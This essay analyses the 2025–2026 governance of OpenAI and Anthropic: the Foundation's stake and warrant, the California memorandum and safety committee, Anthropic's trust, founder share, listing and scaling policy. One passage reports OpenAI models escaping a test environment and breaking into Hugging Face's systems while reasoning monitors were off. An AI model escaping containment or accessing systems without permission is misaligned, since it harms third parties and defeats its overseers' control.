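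These negotiations are good evidence that legal form can constrain a powerful organisation. An ordinary company could have rearranged its board without asking either official. Because OpenAI was a charity, the officials were able to delay a change that its investors had demanded, and the outcome differed greatly from the December 2024 plan.

### The structure before and after

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group when the restructuring closed, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The table compares the old structure, the abandoned plan and the result, and is based mainly on Not For Private Gain's analysis.

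| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Since 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual claim | Investors and staff up to their caps, the nonprofit above them | Shareholders; OpenAI confirmed in May 2025 that the caps would go | Shareholders, without limit |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, by a 2023 press report, and all profit above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26% and a right to more shares if the price rises far enough |
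| Control of the company | The nonprofit's board | Shareholders, with the nonprofit in the minority | A board that only the Foundation appoints |
| Directors' duty | Mission ahead of profit | At best, a balance between them | Mission alone on safety and security, a balance elsewhere |
| Outside enforcement | Attorneys general, through the nonprofit | Shareholders | Attorneys general, through the Foundation and their agreements with OpenAI; shareholders over the balance |

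The nonprofit also lost its special authority over AGI. Microsoft's licence had excluded AGI, which left the board free to keep AGI off the market, but new terms ended that exclusion. The nonprofit can still intervene on safety grounds or replace the company's directors.

### Who gains from the next dollar

Under the old structure, the nonprofit was entitled to about two cents of each extra dollar of profit below the caps and the whole dollar above them. Now the Foundation gets about 26 cents of each extra dollar of value, Microsoft 27 and other shareholders 47. These proportions stay the same however large OpenAI grows, until new share issues dilute them.

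The Foundation therefore gains more than the old nonprofit would have from ordinary growth, and less from extreme success. If *C* is the most that all the capped claims could pay and *V* is the total return, the old nonprofit would have received about *V* − 0.98*C* once *V* exceeded *C*, while the Foundation receives 0.26*V*. These amounts are equal when *V* is about 1.32 times *C*. If the capped claims came to $1 trillion, the Foundation would be better off under the new terms up to a total return of about $1.3 trillion. With a total return of $5 trillion, it would receive $1.3 trillion, where the nonprofit would have received about $4 trillion.

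The new stake also changes the Foundation's incentives. The old nonprofit had little financial interest in whether next year's sales rose. The Foundation can now give away more whenever OpenAI's share price rises, much as the Novo Nordisk Foundation's grants depend on the drugmaker's profits. OpenAI presents this as an advantage, saying the shares align "long-term incentives around impact and growth". It is a drawback for anyone who hoped that a nonprofit would restrain OpenAI's expansion, because the body with the power to do so is now one of the company's largest owners. But the stake also gives the Foundation more to lose from an accident that ruins the company.

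The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price. It pays off if OpenAI Group's share price is more than ten times higher after fifteen years, and the payout grows as the price rises above that level. The Not For Private Gain coalition worries that this will make the Foundation favour speed over caution. However, the coalition describes the condition as a tenfold rise within fifteen years, while OpenAI measures the price when the warrant expires in 2040. Under OpenAI's terms, a rushed launch in 2027 would increase the payout only if the gain in share price lasted another thirteen years.

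The warrant rewards gambling because it pays nothing unless the share price passes a threshold. Suppose the Foundation has $100 of shares and a warrant to buy more shares, now worth $50, at ten times today's price. A cautious plan is certain to multiply the share price by eight, while a reckless plan has a one-in-five chance of multiplying it by thirty and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Counting only the shares, the cautious plan is worth $800 and the reckless one $680 on average. The warrant pays nothing under the cautious plan but $1,000 if the gamble succeeds, which adds $200 on average and brings the reckless plan to $880. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, so the real effect could be much smaller.

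The restructuring has also given the nonprofit money to spend. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI created the for-profit company. It gave $7.6 million in grants in 2024. In March 2026 the Foundation promised $1 billion over the next year, on top of an earlier commitment of $25 billion with no time frame. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this slow, since a private foundation would have to spend 5% of its assets a year and the Foundation's stake was by then worth nearly $200 billion. Even so, $1 billion is more than a hundred times the nonprofit's 2024 grants.

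### What the California memorandum requires

The day before the restructuring, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Department of Justice (2025), and Delaware obtained nearly the same terms. On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI put this rule in the company's charter. The rule is much stricter than the Delaware statute, under which a PBC's directors could weigh a dangerous release against the profit from it.

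The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee has what the memorandum calls an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. It can require precautions or halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's risk thresholds. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a company director.

The memorandum does not define a safety and security issue, and it bases some of the committee's powers on a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published. The rule clearly covers releasing a model with dangerous abilities, but it may not cover lobbying against a safety law. Not For Private Gain expresses regret that the rule does not explicitly cover such lobbying. Directors could probably treat building data centres, cutting prices to win customers or buying a competitor as commercial matters and take profit into account.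 The rule therefore restricts how OpenAI releases its technology much more than how large OpenAI becomes.

Other conditions protect the Foundation's control. It holds the Class N shares, which carry the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or let other shares vote in elections of directors. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or of mission, and must pay for any experts the attorney general hires to review the change. The memorandum gives the attorney general no veto, so he would have to go to court to stop the change. The Foundation's board may also give up the Class N shares, which would end its guaranteed control.

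Shareholders cannot appoint directors, but according to Not For Private Gain, the company's charter lets them dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a dismissal, owners of about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. If new share issues reduced the Foundation's stake to 20%, about 83% would be enough. Investors who voted together could therefore force out a cautious director, though the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

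Neither OpenAI nor California can end the memorandum alone, and a court in San Francisco would settle any dispute. Because the memorandum applies only to these two parties, enforcement depends on California's attorney general, whose state also wants OpenAI to grow. The memorandum begins with OpenAI's contribution to California's jobs and tax revenue, and its first condition keeps the headquarters there. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta announced the promise to stay in California alongside the protections for safety and charitable assets. The British ministers who supervised the East India Company had a similar conflict of interest, since they sometimes wanted the territory it took.

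### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation can dismiss OpenAI Group's directors, but that power means little if the Foundation's directors would have to dismiss themselves. When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and helps the mission and commercial success advance together. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not answer a request for details of how it would keep the Foundation independent.

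California and Delaware required OpenAI to have, within a year, a second director who sat only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. On 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety research, to the Foundation's board alone. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published in October 2026, accepts that this appointment met the condition but suspects it was a public relations move after the summer's safety failures.

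The wording leaves some doubt about whether OpenAI did what it had agreed to do. California's memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", which could mean that one of the October 2025 directors had to leave the company's board, and OpenAI wrote on its page that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation. Delaware's announcement requires only that two Foundation directors stay off the company's board, which Christiano's appointment clearly achieves. An outsider with his expertise may also be more useful to the Foundation than an existing director who had given up a seat on the company's board.

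Christiano and Kolter are two of the Foundation's eleven directors. The other nine are also directors of the company. If a simple majority decides, Christiano and Kolter need the support of four of them to dismiss anyone. Those nine must serve the mission as Foundation directors and, on most questions, balance it against profit as company directors. The memorandum requires them to take annual training on the difference, given by OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

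Some directors also have financial interests in companies that do business with OpenAI. Citing evidence from the Musk trial, *OpenAI Report Card* lists a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares. It puts Altman's stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. The report card calls this pattern self-dealing, though the holdings alone do not show that anyone favoured a supplier. They mean that a leader can gain from OpenAI's growth without owning any of its shares. Weiss made the same point about investors who get around a cap by selling computing services.

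The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence. Not For Private Gain points out that Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. It also reports that OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

### How the safety committee has used its powers

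The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because nothing showed that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026 weakens that claim. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more information, and that nobody had pushed back.

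Delaying a model loses a company sales and can let a rival get ahead, so Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that OpenAI's structure has made it give something up. But Kolter didn't say which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether managers had wanted to wait anyway. The managers' lack of resistance could mean that they respect the committee or that the delays did little harm to the business.

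The committee's role in the most serious incident of 2026 is unknown. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. The coalition Not For Private Gain reports in its September review that in late June staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not have to stop. OpenAI also acknowledged that its systems for monitoring the models' reasoning were not running during those tests. The coalition rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission may count in safety decisions.

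The incident is evidence of poor judgement, but poor judgement alone would not breach the rule, because directors can make a bad decision while considering only the mission. To prove a breach, an attorney general would need evidence that the directors had weighed stockholders' interests, or perhaps that they had left such decisions to managers who did. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation, and it later paused some training. California's attorney general is also investigating, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

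Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, testified that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a grantmaking organisation. The memorandum does not mention staff for the committee, although the report card claims that it requires the Foundation to staff and resource the committee properly. It does oblige OpenAI Group to supply, free of charge, whatever people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board decides what those are if the two disagree. The Foundation's directors can therefore demand staff if the committee lacks them, but most of those directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, which would have to supply the staff.

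### The word "safely"

Ebrahim noticed a change in the mission stated in OpenAI's US tax filings. The filing for 2023 described the aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024, which became public in November 2025, says only that the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity (Fortune, 2026). Ebrahim considers the change significant, and it was widely criticised. *OpenAI Report Card* says that OpenAI removed safety from its mission as part of the restructuring.

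OpenAI's legal purpose did not change. The articles that Not For Private Gain quoted in April 2025 already contained the shorter wording, as did the 2018 Charter. The California memorandum then required the company to adopt the nonprofit's existing mission. Dagens' *OpenAI drops ‘safely’ from mission statement after for-profit restructuring* reports that the wording on the tax form had changed six times in nine filings, and that OpenAI says the goal stayed the same throughout.

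We can therefore infer little about OpenAI's duties from the tax form. The company's charter now requires its directors to put the mission first on safety issues, which binds them more firmly than the word "safely" on a tax return. The other deleted phrase may be more informative. OpenAI could no longer describe its work as unconstrained by a need for financial return once investors had made their money conditional on uncapped shares.

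The report card also says that OpenAI has dismantled safety teams since it changed the wording. But it describes four teams closing over roughly two years, so some probably closed before the restructuring.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk accused Altman and Brockman of stealing a charity. He asked the court to remove them and to award more than $100 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI said he was suing to help his own company, xAI. After a trial that began in April 2026, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had waited too long to sue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed his claims.

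Musk's claim failed because he sued too late, so the court did not have to decide whether his donations and the founders' promises had created a charitable trust, or whether OpenAI had breached it. Those questions could be tried only if an appeal court overturned the finding that he sued too late.

The attorneys general remain free to raise them. The memorandum preserves California's rights in other litigation, and the state's decision not to object depends on OpenAI having supplied accurate and complete information. Musk had a strong motive to enforce OpenAI's purpose, partly because he owned a competitor, but he acted too late. The attorneys general have less personal reason to act, although Jennings has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

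### The planned stock market listing

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed paperwork with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for a stock market listing, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In November, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reported that OpenAI aimed to list in 2027. It had set no date by early December, according to NTV.

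A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, which under the memorandum lasts as long as the Foundation holds the Class N shares. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on the mission that this control and the safety committee's rights would survive a listing. OpenAI had not published that report by September 2026. The listing has brought new scrutiny. *OpenAI Report Card* says that ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to examine Altman's business dealings, and that in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents.

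The prospect of a listing has already affected OpenAI's priorities. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by NTV, Brockman told staff in a memo that OpenAI would become a public company and face closer scrutiny of its business results. He wanted most projects to aim for results within about six months. American press reports said that management had asked staff to prioritise projects that earn money soon over attracting more users. This might slow user growth, but for the sake of revenue rather than the mission.

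OpenAI still needs outside capital. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that it lost $10.9 billion from operations in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $10 billion. NTV reports that OpenAI had raised $11 billion of the $20 billion it was seeking. In 2024 investors made their funding conditional on a new legal form, and they could ask for further changes while OpenAI depends on them. The Foundation's board would have to approve any change to the Foundation's special rights, but nine of the board's eleven members also sit on the board of the company that needs the capital.

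## Anthropic's public benefit corporation, trust and founder share

All seven of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had written most of the Charter. They left over OpenAI's approach to safety and founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation (PBC). When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that he told them it could not. OpenAI's directors, unlike a PBC's, had no duty to consider shareholders' profits.

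The public benefit corporation statute leaves the votes with shareholders, so Anthropic added other arrangements. A trust with no stake in profit elects four of the seven directors. Since the company's stock market listing on 19 November 2026, the founders have also controlled a majority of the votes on most other matters. The trust and the founders therefore both hold power in the name of the same mission, and they could disagree about what it requires.

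Anthropic's founders chose a broad mission from the start. Willison (2026) quotes the company's first charter, which promised advanced AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit instead.

### The trustees and their share

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as a purpose trust under Delaware common law, with the same purpose as Anthropic. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that they serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. A trustee who angers investors can therefore keep the seat, but only with the other trustees' support each year.

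Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that four of the trust's five seats were filled in October 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, Weiss's warning about guardians who know too little applies to the trust.

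The trust holds a single Class T share, which carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect and remove the four Class T directors. The trustees do not vote on other shareholder matters or run the business. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they also cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, so they would need the directors they had chosen to do it.

The trust gained its seats in stages, and at first it could elect only a minority of the board. Under an earlier charter, it was to gain its full power eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, or on 24 May 2027 if that came sooner. Anthropic has since raised $141 billion, by Mowshowitz's count. The trust's power grew as investors put in more money, whereas OpenAI's investors demanded an end to the profit caps as the sums became large. Anthropic's investors may have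 accepted this because they trusted the trustees to be reasonable, or because they expected the trustees to do little.

Anthropic must also notify the trust before it takes certain steps, which according to loops include handing over a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. An earlier charter required five days' notice of a transfer of half or more of the voting power, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Five days would give the trustees time to meet and press their directors to object, but hardly enough to recruit a new director.

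### Ways to change or override the trust

Critics doubted early on that the trust could act against investors' wishes. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not explained how they could do so.

The charter answers part of this objection. loops examined the version in force in early October 2026 and found no provision that lets other shareholders override the trust. The Class T share can become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several other classes agree. Any power to abolish the trust without its consent would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, a separate contract that Anthropic had not published by then. loops presumes that the agreement contains such a power, and Fried and Reiter write that a supermajority of stockholders can dismiss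 the trustees.

A clause from an earlier charter, quoted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, indicates how large such a majority might be. It sets two alternatives. The first requires the founders' voting stock, at least half of the first series of preferred stock and 75% of the votes of the other preferred stock. The second requires 85% of all voting power, excluding the trust's own. Under the second, investors with just over 15% of those votes could protect the trust by withholding them.

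loops also found references in the charter to a voting agreement, which the trust had apparently joined and which was not public either. Such an agreement could oblige the trustees to choose directors in a particular way, though nothing in the charter shows that it does. Outsiders could see that the trust had the right to elect most of the board, but they could not see every condition on that right.

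### The shares in the prospectus

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special class of stock for the founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The terms became public on 26 October in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing. It divides the common stock into five classes:

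| Class | Holder | Right to profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One per share, and 49.9% altogether on general matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | The same as Class A | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | None | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes the four Class T directors |
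| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The Class F share always carries 50.1% of the votes on these matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues.

Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven normally decide. Amodei so cannot direct it alone. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus, adds that some decisions need more than a simple majority. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share generally follows the way Class A holders have voted, which would leave the decision to investors.

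The founders also own ordinary shares, and Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу* puts their combined holding at about 22% of Class A after the listing. Class A carries 49.9% of the general vote, so these shares add about 11 percentage points to the founders' 50.1%. That gives them about 61% in total if all seven vote the same way.

Technology founders often keep control after their companies list. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic is unusual in how completely it separates its founders' votes from their wealth. A founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep their say over the Class F vote. Anthropic justifies the arrangement by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards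 of our mission".

The new share also changes who could threaten the trust. In June, Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, attributed the warning about investors to Harvard Law. Investors alone can no longer assemble a majority on general matters, let alone 85%. If the older 85% threshold survived the listing and counted the Class F votes, the founders would need only about three-fifths of the remaining Class A votes to reach it. The founders' share would then protect the trustees from investors but make them more dependent on the founders' goodwill.

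### A dispute over a release, seat by seat

Suppose Anthropic finishes a powerful model and the founders want to release it at once, but the trustees think it needs another six months of testing. The table lists the directors whom loops named in early October 2026 and gives each an invented vote.

| Seat | Director | Who elects the director after the listing | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dario Amodei | Stockholders, with 50.1% of votes held by the founders | Release |
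| 2 | Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president | The same | Release |
| 3 | Yasmin Razavi, first elected by preferred stockholders | The same | Release |
| 4 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | The trust | Wait |
| 5 | Chris Liddell, a former White House official | The trust | Wait |
| 6 | Vas Narasimhan, head of the drugmaker Novartis | The trust | Wait |
| 7 | Vacant in early October | The trust | Wait, once someone fills the seat |

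With all seven seats filled, the board votes four to three to delay the release. The founders' 50.1% does not help them, because stockholders do not vote on the release. The founders also cannot use their votes to remove the four directors who opposed them.

With the seventh seat empty, the vote is three to three. Under the charter that loops describes, the chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so Amodei releases the model. If that rule still applies, the trustees lose control of the board whenever they leave one of their seats vacant. The seventh seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, and loops urged the trust to fill it.

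The trustees would also lose if one of their own directors agreed with the founders. They could remove that director and elect someone who shared their view, and they would then win the next vote four to three. But finding a replacement takes time, and the founders might release the model in the meantime. A Class T director also owes the same balancing duty as any other director, so he might conclude in good faith that the release was right.

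If the dispute grew worse, the four Class T directors could dismiss Amodei as chief executive. The founders could keep him on the board through their votes for the other three seats, but could not give him his job back. They could also block a merger or a change to the charter, since Delaware law generally requires a stockholder vote for either, but they could not reorganise the company without the trustees' side.

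The trust, which is meant to guard the company's mission, therefore has formal control of the board, as long as it fills its seats and the directors it appoints agree with it. Its control in practice is less certain, because the founders lead the company's daily work and researchers could follow them elsewhere, as most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to follow Altman. Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, also sits on the board's nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Nasdaq's rules allow this because the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from having an independent committee.

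The terms on the prospectus's cover let employees vote on "certain limited matters", which they do not list, and give only the trust the right to choose Class T directors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, which goes further than those terms. But Libnanews reports that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment. If those conditions include a vote by Class E holders, founders and employees might be able to change the trust's powers, which would fit Mowshowitz's reading. This would change the rules after a dispute but would not reverse the board's vote on the model. Employees would also have their own interests in such a vote, since many own shares that would gain from an early release.

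### If the founders leave

The first few departures would concentrate power. With five founders left, three could direct the Class F share, and with three left, two could. A departure could also cause deadlock, since six founders might split three to three. Class A holders would then in effect decide who fills the three general seats.

If fewer than three qualifying founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further period of 450 days begins, according to Libnanews. When that period ends, Anthropic takes back the special share without paying for it, and Class A holders then elect the three general directors.

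The trust would keep its four seats. In the dispute over the model, investors instead of the founders would be behind the other three votes, and the trustees could still win four to three. Investors would also have to wait, because KSL reports that the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. Companies once used this arrangement widely to slow hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have since given it up.

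Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. In that case, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit, but Anthropic would be close to an ordinary PBC.

### The listing and who gains from growth

Anthropic priced its offering at $83 a share, above the range of $70 to $78 it had set on 10 November. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq under the symbol ANT on 19 November, opening at $111.50. The offering of 980 million Class A shares raised $81.3 billion, the most of any initial public offering. Anthropic sold about 956 million of the shares and existing holders sold the rest, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. Underwriters could buy up to 147 million more shares. Moran (2026) estimates in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that this would raise another $12.2 billion.

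Chip and technology companies, including Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft, bought a further $26 billion of stock privately. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that at $83 a share the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares that employees and others may still receive. Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of the stock. Class N stock keeps many of the company's business partners from voting, but it gives them the same interest in profit as any other shareholder. Partners that sell chips or computing capacity can also earn money from Anthropic's growth in the way Weiss described, whatever happens to the share price.

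Each founder owned between 241 million and 245 million shares on 30 September and planned to sell just over 3.3 million of them, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At $83 a share, each founder's remaining stake would be worth about $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If all seven do so at that price, each will keep about $4 billion, and together they will give away more than $110 billion.

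The pledge reduces a founder's personal gain from growth but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose delaying a model cuts the share price by 10% and the value of a founder's stake by $2 billion. He would have given $1.6 billion of that to charity and kept $400 million. If he cares only about his own fortune, he has much less reason to oppose the delay than he would without the pledge. If he cares deeply about the causes he supports, he may mind losing the full $2 billion.

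The founders' pledge seriously limits their personal enrichment but barely limits their power. A founder who gives away his shares does not lose any say over the Class F vote, and if the founders choose which causes receive the money, they will also gain influence as donors.

Anthropic has set aside another 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, for a Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth $70 billion at the offering price. Like any shareholder, the fund gains when the company grows, but it has no general vote, so it cannot restrain the company on the public's behalf.

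The company's purchases of computing capacity create a different pressure. Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion in commitments in the October prospectus. The amended version listed about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion annualised. If revenue stopped growing, the next year's payments would take all of it, leaving nothing for salaries.

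Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing and the private sale brought in about another $105 billion. It could afford to hold back a model for some months. But its reserves cover only about a quarter of what it has promised to spend, so a long halt would force it to find new capital, resell capacity or renegotiate. Its spending contracts bind the company whoever elects its directors, so a trustee who wants to stop development in 2028 will have to consider bills that managers agreed to in 2026.

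Anthropic warns investors that it may make decisions that "conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", in a passage quoted by The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The warning makes it harder for shareholders to complain later that the company misled them, but it does not commit the company to any particular sacrifice.

### The pledge to pause

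Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company requires of itself as its models become more capable. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready, but Anthropic dropped that pledge in a new version on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

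The old pledge was valuable as evidence because Anthropic named something it would give up. But no outsider could enforce the pledge, and Anthropic withdrew it as competition grew. Neither PBC status nor the trust prevented this. The company was still private, so public investors cannot have been the cause. A better explanation is pressure from rivals, staff and suppliers, consistent with the prediction in the Harvard chapter on amoral drift, together with a sincere belief that stopping alone would do no good.

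Amodei has since argued for slowing down. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down on its own, because it thinks the rest has to happen across the industry. (It did briefly pause some of its riskier training in August.)

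In a message on the day of the listing, Amodei made a broader promise that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The promise made no exception for a company without a lead, so it is hard to reconcile with the February policy. It also set no threshold that a trustee or shareholder could use to show that Anthropic had broken it.

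### The refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic made a more tangible sacrifice in its dispute with the Pentagon, also called the Department of War. Earlier in 2026, the company refused terms that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, insisting on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The department responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened the company's sales to military contractors as well as to the department itself.

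On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to a timeline in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. But Anthropic could not have counted on winning when it refused. It risked losing business and antagonised a government that had many other ways to hurt it.

The refusal is among the best evidence that Anthropic will sometimes put its principles above revenue. Its cost is harder to estimate. Revenue rose from $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the same months of 2026, so any lost military sales were small compared with the company's growth. The refusal may also have attracted staff and customers who admired it.

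It is also uncertain how much the legal form contributed. An ordinary company's directors could probably have refused the same terms under the business judgment rule, by arguing that accepting them would damage the brand or drive away researchers. The trust and the PBC duty gave Anthropic's leaders extra protection against a shareholder who disagreed. But the decision fits the founders' long-held views, and they might have made it under any legal form.

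Anthropic gave up revenue and some market access, but it kept a good deal of power by successfully defending its right to decide how a government could use its technology. People who distrust the military may welcome this, while people who distrust large companies may see an unelected firm setting terms for an elected government.

### The argument for staying at the frontier

Anthropic's leaders fear advanced AI and build it anyway. They have defended this choice for years, including in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), and the reasoning goes roughly as follows:

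1. Other companies will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
2. Some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need access to those models to study them.
3. Governments and competitors pay most attention to companies that build leading systems.
4. A careful company can therefore do more good at the frontier than behind it.

Anthropic's conduct gives some support to the third step. Amodei's call to slow down drew attention because he ran one of the leading laboratories, and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon would not have mattered if the company had little to offer it. The second step is also plausible, but if developers gave outside researchers access to study dangerous models, Anthropic would need less capacity of its own.

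Critics object that the argument turns the mission into a reason to gain power. If influence over AI depends on being among the leaders, then every new data centre, customer and investor serves the mission. The company is openly making the instrumental argument described earlier. A profit-seeking company might stop expanding once expansion was no longer profitable, but that limit does not apply to a company that expects to do good with its influence.

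The February change to the scaling policy strengthens this objection. Anthropic will now consider a pause only if it is well ahead, so anyone inside the company who wants the option of pausing must first want a lead. If two laboratories adopt the same rule and stay level, neither will ever pause, even though each could sincerely say it was racing in order to be able to stop.

Anthropic's founders reasoned as OpenAI's founders had about Google, and each group added another well-funded competitor. The argument starts by assuming that others will go ahead regardless, but Anthropic's success may make them go faster. The company would have to show that its influence on safety outweighs this effect, and nobody has measured either.

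*What could be more topical on the EAF* argues more specifically that Anthropic committed to sounding the alarm or pressing for pauses if the evidence became alarming, but never explained how it would decide to stop scaling up its models. It attributes the company's choices more to fundraising and competition than to its formal safety processes. The public evidence doesn't fully support that claim, since outsiders seldom know why managers made a decision. It is easier to confirm that Anthropic lacked a stated criterion for stopping, because Amodei's listing-day promise doesn't include one.

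The dispute has sharpened because Anthropic wants its AI to help build better AI. Mowshowitz describes this as the core of the business plan in the prospectus, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026) reports that on the eve of the listing, about 80 researchers, executives and academics, including the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, called Anthropic reckless. They were particularly worried about AI's growing ability to build new versions of itself.

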